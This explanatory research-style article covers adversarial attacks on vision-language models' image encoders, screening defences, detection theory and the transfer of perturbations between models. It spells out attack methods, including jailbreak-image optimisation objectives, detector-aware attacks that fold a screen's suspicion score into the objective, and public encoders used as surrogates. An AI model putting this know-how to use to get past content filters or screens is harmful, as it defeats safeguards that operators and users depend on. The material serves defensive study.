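# Screening Inputs to Multimodal AI Models, and How Adversarial Perturbations Transfer Between Encoders

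## How multimodal models read images and where screening fits

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts images or sound as well as text. The most common kind, the vision-language model, takes pictures and text and answers in text, for example to caption a photograph or add up a receipt. Before the model answers, a neural network called an encoder turns the picture's pixels into vectors of numbers. Small, deliberate changes to the pixels, called adversarial perturbations, can change those vectors a lot while the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers have studied these perturbations for more than a decade. One defence is a screen, a separate encoder, detector or filter that checks each input before the model processes it. The model behind the screen is called the protected model. How much a screen helps depends largely on transfer, meaning whether an input that misleads one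 network also misleads another.

### From pixels to an answer

Gemma 3, a family of open models, is a useful example because its developers published the sizes of its parts. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that accepts only squares of 896 by 896 pixels, so software first resizes the user's photograph to that shape. Resizing a long or very detailed picture can make text unreadable and small objects disappear, so Gemma 3 has an optional step that cuts the picture into crops and encodes each one.

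The encoder then divides the square into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch holds 588 numbers (196 pixels in three colours). Each layer of the network updates every patch's vector using all the others, and the last layer outputs 4,096 vectors. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, and the resulting 256 vectors are the image's embedding. Some encoders also condense the whole image into a single vector, which is also called an embedding.

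A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its own vectors have a different length. A projector, usually one or two small layers, converts them. In Gemma 3 it is a single matrix multiplication. The language model then handles the converted vectors as it handles the user's words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in the Qwen2.5-VL models, the converted patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a model that puts the image tokens before the question. The language model then produces its answer token by token.

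Other models pass images to the language model in different ways. Llama 3.2 feeds the visual vectors into extra layers spread through the language model rather than into the prompt, according to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes taking features from three depths of the encoder and adding them to the first three layers of the language model, alongside the usual tokens. A perturbation that controls only the encoder's final output therefore leaves the other routes uncontrolled. Gemma 4 keeps the image's proportions and lets the operator cap the number of image tokens at between 70 and 1,120. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the largest model's score on a test of reading infographics as 92.0 with the highest cap and 82.8 with a cap of 280.

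So the language model only gets the image information that remains after resizing and encoding. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 models from 70 encoders and three language models. They predicted the models' ranking, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.90, just by checking whether images with similar embeddings had captions that the language model also treats as similar. The two smallest Gemma 4 models process sound in a similar way, cutting it into 40-millisecond chunks and passing them through an audio encoder with 305 million parameters.

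### A few public encoders in many models

Training an encoder takes a great deal of data, so most developers start from one that has already been released. Four families are common. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on captioned pictures to move each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Google's SigLIP scores each pair separately as matching or not, which makes training on large batches more efficient. EVA-CLIP is trained first to fill in hidden parts of images and then on captions, and InternViT is the encoder of the InternVL models. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), which compares them, lists sizes from about 90 million parameters for the smaller SigLIP to 8.2 billion for the largest EVA-CLIP.

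Many multimodal models share image encoders. Among the models tested in *When Surfaces Lie* (2026), LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, OpenFlamingo and one version of BLIP-2 use the same CLIP encoder, while another version of BLIP-2 shares an EVA-CLIP encoder with InstructBLIP. PaliGemma, LLaVA-OneVision, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL all use encoders derived from SigLIP or its successor. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes pairing a ready-made encoder with a ready-made language model as the common approach.

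An attacker may therefore be able to download the encoder, the part of the model most exposed to the picture, for free, even when the rest is secret. The downloaded copy serves as a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect and use to compute a perturbation meant for another model. Attacking the encoder alone also takes less computation than attacking the whole model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, report that the encoder has between 1.6% and 18% of all parameters in four open models. On one of them, attacking through the encoder alone took about 100 seconds per image, while attacking through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes. They argue that an attacker could use such images against any system with the same encoder. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they leave transfer between models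 to future work.

How well the public copy works as a surrogate depends on what the developer did with the encoder afterwards. Google DeepMind tuned SigLIP for Gemma 3, then froze it and used the identical encoder in the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, so a perturbation shifts the embedding by the same amount in all three. Qwen started from the official SigLIP 2 weights and continued training them. InternVL3's encoder also changed during joint training with the language model, and *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses this contrast with Gemma 3 in its design. For models like Qwen's and InternVL3, the original public encoder is related but not identical to the one in use, so whether a perturbation still works needs to be measured.

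Developers may also reuse encoders less. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models still use a pretrained encoder, but that Kimi K3's was trained from scratch together with the language model and that several recent models have none. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, for instance, replaces the encoder with one large matrix multiplication on raw patches. In the paper's controlled experiments, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one for the same total computation, while models without any parameters reserved for vision did worse at answering questions about images. If developers follow that result, they will keep using encoders but may share them less. Fewer closed products would then contain a public encoder that an attacker could exploit, though an attacker with the weights of a whole model could still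 compute a perturbation through it.

### What a perturbation is

Write *x* for an image as a list of pixel values, *d* for the change, and *f* for the encoder. An attacker who wants the model to take *x* for some other picture *t* looks for the change that solves

minimise D( *f*(*x* + *d*), *f*(*t*) ), subject to −*e* ≤ *dᵢ* ≤ *e* for every pixel value *i*.

D is a distance between two embeddings; Zini and colleagues use the mean squared difference. The perturbation budget *e* is the most that any pixel value may change, a limit papers usually write as ‖*d*‖∞ ≤ *e*. An attacker with no particular target maximises D( *f*(*x* + *d*), *f*(*x*) ), moving the embedding as far as possible from its original position in any direction.

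A common budget is 8/255, one of the budgets Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) use in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. An ordinary image file stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

The standard way to find *d* is projected gradient descent. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction of change that would improve the attacker's objective. The algorithm moves every value a small step in that direction, returns any value that has exceeded the budget to the limit (this is the projection), then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Suppose the step is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing toward more red in one pixel. Its red value goes from 120 to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next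 step would make it 130, which exceeds the budget, so the projection returns it to 128. Other pixel values may rise and then fall, because the best direction for each one changes as the others move.

Changes this small can be enough because their effects add up across the image. A small input image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the encoder responds slightly and about equally to each one. With random noise, most of the effects cancel out, and the total grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388. In a computed perturbation of the same size, every change has the sign that pushes the output in the intended direction, so the total effect is about 388 times as large. This is a rough estimate that holds only for small changes, since real encoders are not linear, but it explains why an image that is still read correctly under ordinary noise can be misread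 under a perturbation of the same size.

An attack can also target the model's answer instead of the embedding. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* gives PaliGemma 2 a picture of a red traffic light and asks whether to stop or go. The algorithm then raises the model's score for "go" relative to its score for "stop". After four steps "stop" still led by 1.3 points, but after twenty "go" led by 8.1, or odds of more than 3,000 to 1.

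### Two goals for an attacker

In the traffic-light case, the attacker wants the model to describe a different picture from the one a person would see. Zini and colleagues measured how hard this is on four open models, using 1,000 random pairs of photographs and a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. They made the model describe the chosen target picture in 41% of attempts on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Spoiling the original description, with no particular target, worked at least 93% of the time on all four. That figure may be inflated, because another language model judged whether the description had changed by comparing one-sentence captions, and it may have mistaken rewordings for changes in meaning. The spread in the targeted success rates is more informative. Even at a budget of 0.20, which allows 51 steps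 and is hard to call imperceptible, the rate on Phi-3.5-Vision stayed below 2%, so full access to an encoder does not guarantee control over what the model reports.

The other goal is to make the model obey a harmful request, which is called jailbreaking. The attacker pairs a perturbed image with a written request that the model would normally refuse. What the picture shows hardly matters. The attacker usually optimises the perturbation to make a particular reply more likely. In the notation of Malik and colleagues, this means minimising −Σ log P( *y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎, *x* + *d*, *p* ), where *p* is the request and *y*ₜ is token *t* of the wanted reply. One image may work for many requests. Zini and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues found a single optimised image that universally jailbreaks models. A universal perturbation is a related case, in which one fixed change works when added to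 many different images.

Attackers pursue both goals through the encoder, and some evidence suggests that it is the weak point for both. Malik and colleagues built models around encoders trained on perturbed images, without training specifically against jailbreaks. These models kept much more of their accuracy under attack in captioning and question answering, and they produced much less toxic text in response to jailbreak attempts.

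### Manipulations that are not perturbations

An attacker can also put readable text in an image, for example by photographing a note with an instruction on it. This requires no gradients and no knowledge of the encoder. The encoder processes the text correctly, and the attack succeeds if the language model follows the instruction. The same image works on any model that can read text and tends to follow such instructions, so transfer between encoders is hardly an issue.

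Resizing creates a different weakness. When software reduces a picture from 3,584 pixels wide to 896, each pixel of the small copy stands for a block of 16 in the original. A crude method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 15, so an attacker who alters only the kept pixels can make the small copy show something that a viewer of the original would overlook. Better methods average over the block, which makes this much harder.

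Finally, in a patch attack, the attacker controls only one region of the image but can change it by any amount. The patch could be a sticker on a road sign or an advertisement in a screenshot that a computer-using agent processes. NVIDIA describes its own patches as brittle, needing almost pixel-perfect placement unless the attacker accounts for movement and lighting changes when computing them.

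### Where a screen can sit and what it looks for

A screen can check the file as the user uploaded it or the resized copy, which contains the exact pixels that the protected model's encoder will receive. This choice matters most for images that look different at different sizes. If a screen resizes such an image to 224 pixels when the model uses 896, it may approve a different picture from the one the model receives. A separate encoder can also run beside the protected model's own, so that software can compare their outputs. This adds little computation, given the sizes that Zini and colleagues report: 125 to 670 million parameters for an encoder and 3 to 8 billion for a whole model. Operators often add a check on the finished answer, and NVIDIA lists both input and output sanitization among the safeguards for a complete system.

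What a screen looks for is a separate choice. Some detectors search for signs of manipulation, such as unnatural pixel statistics or an embedding that moves too far when the image is slightly blurred. Others search for harmful content. Many of these are guard models, multimodal language models that developers have trained to label inputs or answers as safe or unsafe. Neither approach covers the whole field:

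| Input | Detector of manipulation | Filter for harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed photo, wrong description wanted | Has traces to find | Has nothing harmful to find |
| Perturbed photo with a harmful request | Has traces to find | Can object to the request, less easily to the photo |
| Readable instruction in the image | Finds an ordinary picture of text | Can object if it reads the text and recognises its purpose |
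| Image that changes when resized | Can compare the copies before and after | Must check the resized copy |

An adversarial perturbation can mislead a harmful-content filter that contains an encoder. If perturbations transfer easily between encoders, attackers can use public surrogates to attack closed models, and the same image may well mislead the filter's encoder too. If transfer is poor, closed models are safer, and disagreement between two encoders about the same image is a useful warning sign, although an attacker could defeat this check by computing a perturbation that works on both.

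### What the attacker knows

Studies differ most in what they assume the attacker knows, and results under one assumption are weak evidence about another. An attacker who is unaware of the screen targets only the protected model. Malik and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the attacker has the model's weights and gradients but does not know that the operator randomly transforms each image before use. They call this setting black-box, but that term usually means the attacker has access to the model's outputs at most. By the usual definitions, their attacker has white-box access to the model, meaning full access to its weights, but is unaware of the defence.

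An attacker may also know that a screen exists without having access to it. They can then build an imitation to use as a second surrogate and hope the attack transfers to the real screen, or send trial images and note which ones get through, if the service reveals this. With full access to the screen, the attacker can add its suspicion score *s* to the objective and minimise D( *f*(*x* + *d*), *f*(*t*) ) + *c*·*s*(*x* + *d*), where *c* sets the weight given to evasion. An attack designed to fool both the protected model and the screen is called a detector-aware attack, or an adaptive attack. It has to fool both within one perturbation budget, and experiments are needed to determine how far these two goals conflict.

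### Measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, so it depends on how the study defines that goal. In transfer tests, it also depends on the denominator. Suppose 80 of 100 images succeed on the surrogate and 20 of those also succeed on a second model. The transfer rate is 20% of all attempts, or 25% of the images that succeeded on the surrogate.

A screen's false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms when most inputs are clean. If a service receives a million images a day, 100 of them manipulated, a screen that catches 90 of those and has a 1% false-positive rate also flags about 10,000 clean images. Only about one flag in 112 is correct.

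ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random manipulated input above a random clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, it can obscure how a detector performs at the strict thresholds a real service needs. A detector that ranks 90% of manipulated images above every clean image and the rest below them all has an ROC-AUC of 90%, and it catches 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A detector that ranks every manipulated image above 90% of the clean ones but below the other 10% also has an ROC-AUC of 90%, but it catches no attacks at that false-positive rate.

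When a model and a screen work together, the relevant measure is the share of attempts that fool both. Separate results for the model and the screen are not enough to calculate it. If 40% of images mislead the model and 50% get past the screen, anywhere from 0% to 40% could do both, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

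## Theory of detection: what a reliable detector would imply

Against a worst-case attacker, detecting a perturbed image is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems. A detector only has to notice that something is wrong, so that the operator can refuse the image, while a classifier, a model that assigns each image one of a fixed set of labels, has to recover the right label. But Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that is reliable for perturbations up to some size can be used to build a classifier that is reliable up to half that size, though the classifier would be far too slow to use.

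Tramèr introduces the problem with two invented claims about CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Defence A is a classifier that labels 90% of the images correctly under every perturbation of up to 4/255. Defence B can also reject images, and for 90% of the images in the set it never accepts a wrong label under perturbations of up to 8/255. Researchers would doubt A at once because the best real classifier managed about 79% at 4/255, but they had no such benchmark for B. By the theorem, the two claims are equivalent, apart from computing time.

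### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr treats the detector and the classifier behind it as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image *x*, at budget *e*, if it labels *x* correctly and either labels each image within distance *e* of *x* correctly or rejects it. The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything.

Now take an image *z* that an attacker has moved by at most *e*/2 from *x*. The new classifier works like this:

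1. Run the system on *z*. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects *z*, search the images within *e*/2 of *z* for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

For an image *x* on which the system is robust, the search always succeeds, because *x* lies within *e*/2 of *z* and the system accepts *x*. The search may stop at some other accepted image *w*, but the system also labels *w* correctly, so the classifier does not have to identify *x*. The distance from *x* to *z* is at most *e*/2, and from *z* to *w* at most another *e*/2, so *w* is within *e* of *x*, and the system gives every accepted image in that range the right label.

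Suppose each image is a single number. A photograph of a red light is at 10, one of a green light is at 16, and *e* is 4. The system labels everything up to 11 "stop" and everything from 15 "go", and it rejects whatever falls in between. An attacker who starts at 10 can reach at most 14, which the system rejects.

Now the attacker moves the red light to 12. The system rejects 12, so the classifier searches from 10 to 14. The accepted numbers in that range run from 10 to 11, and all are labeled "stop". The guarantee ends at *e*/2 because after a larger move, such as to 13, the search runs from 11 to 15 and could return "stop" from one end or "go" from the other.

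The argument applies to each image separately, so a system that is robust on 75% of images at *e* yields a classifier that is robust on at least 75% at *e*/2. Tramèr compares this to the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

He also proves the converse. A classifier that is robust at *e*/2 becomes a detector if it rejects every image that has a differently labelled image within *e*/2. On the line, a classifier that switches from "stop" to "go" at 13 recovers the rejection zone between 11 and 15. To get a false label accepted, an attacker has to go *e*/2 past the boundary. The drawback is that the system also rejects clean images near the boundary.

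### A check on 14 published detectors

Researchers can use the theorem to judge a detector's claims before anyone has attacked it, by halving the perturbation budget and comparing the claim with the best known classifier at that smaller budget. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted the rates of wrongly flagged clean images, missed attacks, and ordinary classifier mistakes from 100%. This may count some images twice, so it can understate the claim.

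A detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 had CIFAR-10 figures of 20%, 19% and 5%, which leave 56% when subtracted from 100%. Its perturbation budget was an ℓ2 distance of 4, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The claim therefore implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at distance 2, whereas the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the detector's budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another.

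For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier better than any known. Some gaps were large, such as 75% against 30% for a detector by Miller and colleagues. Ordinary improvements in classifiers could close others, such as 7% against 5% for one by Yu and colleagues. The claims for the other two detectors, one by Roth and colleagues and one by Jha and colleagues, implied classifiers worse than the best known. That makes the claims less surprising but does not show that the detectors work.

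Tramèr attributes the implausible figures mainly to how the defences were tested. Most authors had used fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and other researchers later broke several of the defences. He treated results against fixed attacks as estimates of worst-case performance, so the check casts doubt on that interpretation, not on the measurements.

The argument also assumes that more computing power alone would not produce a robust classifier. Small perturbations do not fool people, so robust classifiers presumably exist, and the existence of a slow one would not be surprising. But Tramèr's construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence he cites suggests that data limits robustness more than computation does. Classifiers trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images already classify 100% of the perturbed training images correctly but still fail on new ones. Tramèr says he does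 not know whether extra computation could help.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a task on which a defender who computes more after seeing the input withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The proof needs cryptographic assumptions and a task in which an input can have many valid answers, so it is weak evidence about photographs. But it shows that the assumption behind the check does not always hold.

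Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier from 2020 had 39% accuracy under any change of up to 4/255, and a certified detector from 2021 reached 37% under any change of up to 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the classifier had 33% accuracy and the detector had 32%.

The same check applies to newer claims such as *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which claims that perturbations necessarily create inconsistencies between two representations of an image, and that a simple threshold detects them with a bounded error rate. If that bound covers every misleading perturbation up to some size, it implies a classifier that withstands perturbations up to half that size, and the accuracy of that classifier is the first figure to check. *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples* (2024) gives a statistical reason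 for caution. It considers an attacker who sees a series of random numbers and then alters them. If the changes are below a certain size, the attacker can make the altered series look like a fresh random sample, and no test can reliably detect the changes. The threshold itself does not carry over to images, because they are not series of independent random numbers.

### What rejection costs

Tramèr's definition penalises a system for rejecting a clean image but not for rejecting a barely altered one. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that in practice someone has to deal with each rejection. They examined an earlier defence that scored 75.5% on MNIST under Tramèr's definition, with pixel changes of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 99.3% of the test digits, the defence rejected at least one altered version in which no pixel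 had changed by more than 0.02.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to narrow the rejection zone. On the line, the system would reject only between 12 and 14. The red light at 10 is now labelled "stop" after any move of less than 2, and at worst it is rejected after a move of between 2 and 4. They prove that no method can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. They also tested a practical version, which uses projected gradient descent to look for a nearby input with a different label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it withstood attacks designed for it on 57% of images, compared with 50% for the best rival. The claim passes Tramèr's check because 57% is well below the 79% that classifiers reach at half the perturbation budget.

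Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, say that Tramèr's construction takes too much computation to deploy. They use the classifier's margin instead, which is its top label's score minus the runner-up's. If *L* bounds how fast the scores can change as the image changes, then an image whose label was flipped by a perturbation of size *e* has a margin of at most √2·*L*·*e*. A detector that rejects every image with a margin at or below this bound is therefore guaranteed to catch every successful attack of size *e* or less, however the attacker computed it.

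The detector also rejects many clean images. On a network designed to have a known *L*, its false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.5% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and 58.5% at 0.5. Ordinary networks have no useful known *L*, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it around each image. On a standard network at 0.5, their detector caught every attack in the main test but rejected 93.6% of clean images. When the network was trained on perturbed images, the false-positive rate fell to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. It improved because the underlying classifier had become more robust, as the theory would predict. Estimating *L* also weakens the guarantee, which formally covered 62% to 82% of the attacks on the standard network. The operator cannot tell whether a given attack is covered, because that depends on the clean original, which the operator does not have.

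### A separate encoder or a secret key

The theorem also applies to a screen with its own encoder, because the proof uses only the final output of the combined system. If a protected model and its screen are together robust at *e*, the search turns the pair into a model that is robust at *e*/2 and never rejects an input. The same holds for a vision-language model that answers in sentences, as long as one can say which answers are acceptable for the original image. A second encoder can still make the pair more robust, but a large worst-case gain in detection would imply a large gain in reading images correctly too.

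Tramèr notes that the proof also extends to systems that use secret randomness. For example, suppose the operator draws a new secret key for each image. For a clean image, at least 90% of keys lead to the right label, and for any image within *e* of it, at most 10% lead to a wrong one. The slow classifier can try every key, so it searches within *e*/2 of *z* for the image that the most keys accept. The clean image is in range, so at least 90% of keys accept the image it finds. That image is within *e* of the clean one, so at most 10% of keys give it a wrong label, and at least 80% give it the right one.

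In practice, a secret key may still make the attacker's search harder, but repeated attempts reduce that benefit. An image with a 10% chance of getting through on each try has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. Tramèr leaves open whether randomness at the time of use can make models more robust.

Letting the defender learn from the images under test does help. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, accept the equivalence for rejection alone, but their system sees a batch of unlabelled and possibly perturbed images before it settles on a classifier. It then applies Tramèr's rejection rule with a radius of *e*/3. In theory, this combination tolerates perturbations three times as large as learning from the batch does without rejection, although the procedure may fail to find a suitable classifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it reached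 73.9%, against 66.6% for the best earlier classifier, which could not reject. It would be hard to use in a service that processes images one at a time, because it has to train on each batch.

### Where the theorem stops

The classifier in the proof is slow because it has to search a huge number of candidate images. Even if each of the 150,528 values in a small input image could only go up or down by a fixed amount, there would be 2 to the power of 150,528 candidates. Gradient methods can search faster but may miss the accepted image. The theorem also assumes an attacker who finds any harmful perturbation that exists, so it does not rule out a screen that makes such perturbations computationally hard to find without removing them. As Gluch and colleagues recount, Garg and colleagues (2020) used digital signatures to build classifiers that resist every attacker with realistic computing power,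 on tasks where no classifier resists an attacker with unlimited computing power. Tramèr calls such tasks unnatural, and nobody has shown that tasks involving photographs are like them.

The theorem provides neither a limit nor a guarantee for other attacks, because its proof has to add up distances. This step fails for patches because adding one patch to an image and then another elsewhere produces an image that differs from the original by two patches, which is more than the attacker may use. A readable instruction can change many pixels by any amount, and a jailbreak image can start from noise, with no original for the screen to protect.

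Gluch and colleagues let the attacker submit any input but limit the computing power of both sides. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a single attack that fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, or a single defence that withstands every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's resources, or both. In that defence, a second model checks the first, and a secret coin toss decides whether to flag the inputs that the second model marks as suspicious or those that the two models classify differently.

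This resembles a screen that compares two encoders, but the proven guarantees are weak. In one setting, the attacker's inputs either cause errors at most 54% of the time or get flagged at a rate that differs from the normal rate by 0.001. The proof also requires each input to have a single correct label. Two different captions can both be right, so disagreement is a less reliable sign of an attack when the model answers in sentences.

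A screen that uses little compute has a further problem if the protected model can work out things that the screen has no time to compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful text prompts from harmless ones. The harmful request is encoded in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways. Their theorem rules out a general method for building a fast filter for any model, but a small screen could still work well for a particular one.

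## Theory of transfer: when a perturbation works on a second encoder

The proofs about detection assume an attacker who can find any harmful perturbation that exists. An attacker who has only a surrogate depends on transfer instead, as does a defender who hopes a second encoder will detect what the protected model's encoder missed. Early explanations of transfer were based on the shape of the models and their training data, while a more recent one is based on where in the model the attack acts.

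### Shared directions and shared features

A perturbation has a size and a direction, which is the pattern of which pixels it brightens and which it darkens. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many directions mislead a model. For each handwritten digit, they searched for perturbations at right angles to one another, so that none partly repeated another. They found an average of about 44 per digit on a simple network, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper network. Between two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, only about 2 out of 15 transferred.

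They also measured how far a digit has to be perturbed before each model classifies it differently. For most pairs of models, the two decision boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit, so a perturbation that goes well past one usually crosses the other. But Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit set on which perturbations fail to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) reports that many directions fail to transfer even between linear classifiers, although an attacker can construct some that transfer with high probability.

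In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced the shared directions to the training data. Photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the label, and a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. To show this, they perturbed CIFAR-10 training pictures until a classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures got 63.3% of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about the new classes.

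If separately trained models learn the same faint patterns, a perturbation that alters those patterns will mislead all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. The original perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from a similar relabelled set. Ilyas and colleagues accept that perturbations can have other causes, citing Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and from which a new classifier cannot learn well.

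### Two networks that compute the same function

Neither account explains why image jailbreaks later failed to transfer in *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*, which covered more than 40 models. Perturbations do transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, which first appeared in October 2025, attributes the difference to where the attack takes place. A data-space attack changes what every model receives, such as pixels or text, while a representation-space attack changes the vectors inside one model. The study argues that data-space attacks can transfer, but representation-space attacks generally cannot unless the models' internal vectors line up.

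For example, suppose two networks score how red a picture is, and each stores two numbers internally. Network A stores redness in slot 1 and roundness in slot 2, and network B does the reverse. Each computes its score from its own redness slot, so they give every picture the same score. If a picture has redness 3 and roundness 1, repainting it to redness 5 raises both scores from 3 to 5. Adding 2 to slot 1 inside each network instead raises only A's score, because B's slot 1 holds roundness, which doesn't affect its score.

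The proof generalises this to *H* internal numbers. Network A turns an input *x* into a vector *φ*(*x*) and computes the score *w*·*φ*(*x*), where *w* is a list of weights. Network B uses the vector *Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is a rotation or reflection of the *H*-dimensional space. The two uses of *Q* cancel, so the networks give the same score for every input, and any data-space attack on A works equally well on B.

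Now let the attacker add a vector *r* of length *e* to the internal vector. The best choice for A points along *w* and raises the score by *e*‖*w*‖. The same *r* changes B's score by *w*·(*Qr*). The share of the effect that survives is

*R* = *θ*·(*Qθ*), where *θ* = *w*/‖*w*‖.

If *Q* is random, *R* behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. It averages zero, is as likely to be negative as positive, and has a typical size of 1/√*H*. The chance that its size reaches some value *a* is at most 2·exp(−(*H* − 1)*a*²/2). Several of the language models in the study use vectors of 4,096 numbers. With *H* = 4,096, about 1/64 of the effect typically survives, and the chance that a tenth or more survives is below three in a billion.

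The calculation requires a rotation that is independent of the attack. The study acknowledges that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. The proof shows that two models can behave identically and still have incompatible internal vectors, but whether this is true of two particular encoders has to be measured.

### Tests on trained models

The researchers first compared the two kinds of attack on image classifiers. A universal perturbation of the pixels worked about as well on other classifiers as on its source classifier, or slightly less well. Universal changes to the vectors at various hidden layers worked on the source classifier but not on others with the same architecture, including classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

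For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, each a set of 80 vectors inserted before the user's request. The vectors need not match any words, so nobody could type them. The researchers took eight models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters and divided them into three groups by vector length. They computed soft prompts on one model and inserted them into the others in its group. Many made the source model comply with harmful requests, but they almost always failed on the other models. The optimisation was unstable and sometimes failed even on the source model, which the researchers list as a limit on their conclusions.

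The third test attacked vision-language models through text alone. The researchers computed strings of characters to add to harmful requests, using two models from one family for each string, and tried the strings on 14 other models with various language models and image encoders. Every string transferred to other models, though its success varied by model. Attacks can therefore transfer between vision-language models, so the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer must come from the way images enter the models.

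### When representations line up

Despite the earlier failures, soft prompts transferred consistently between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 models with different weights but similar internal vectors. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other models as on the source model.

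Two measurements help explain the difference. Cosine similarity measures how closely two models' vectors for the same text align, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. It was above 0.9 among the fine-tuned relatives and below 0.05 between independently developed models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the similarities between texts in one model match those in the other, and rotating one model's vectors does not affect it. CKA was above 0.99 among the relatives, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. Two models can therefore organise texts in nearly the same way while using different internal axes, much like the two networks in the proof.

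*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found a similar pattern in small artificial models that store several features in the same dimensions. As the models' arrangements of features became more alike, transfer rose from 5% to 98%.

For vision-language models, the obstacle to transfer seems to lie before the language model. The researchers ran 100 small photographs through the models and found that no two models had similar vectors just after the projector, although models built on the same language model had very similar vectors by its last layer. When the researchers optimised the vectors after the projector instead of the pixels, the attacks transferred. Their transfer presumably depends on how similar the language models are, since soft prompts fail between unrelated ones. An ordinary attacker cannot use this method, because they can change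 the pixels but not those vectors.

Text attacks also depend on internal similarity, so the division between the two kinds of attack is less sharp than the proof suggests. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. They measured similarity by how often two models agreed on which harmless prompts were nearest neighbours. In very similar pairs, a prompt's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs showed the same link, so similarity favours transfer but isn't necessary for it. They then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The two became more similar, and jailbreaks computed on the imitator worked better on the original. This is better evidence than the correlation that similarity causes transfer,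 although imitation may also change other properties of the model.

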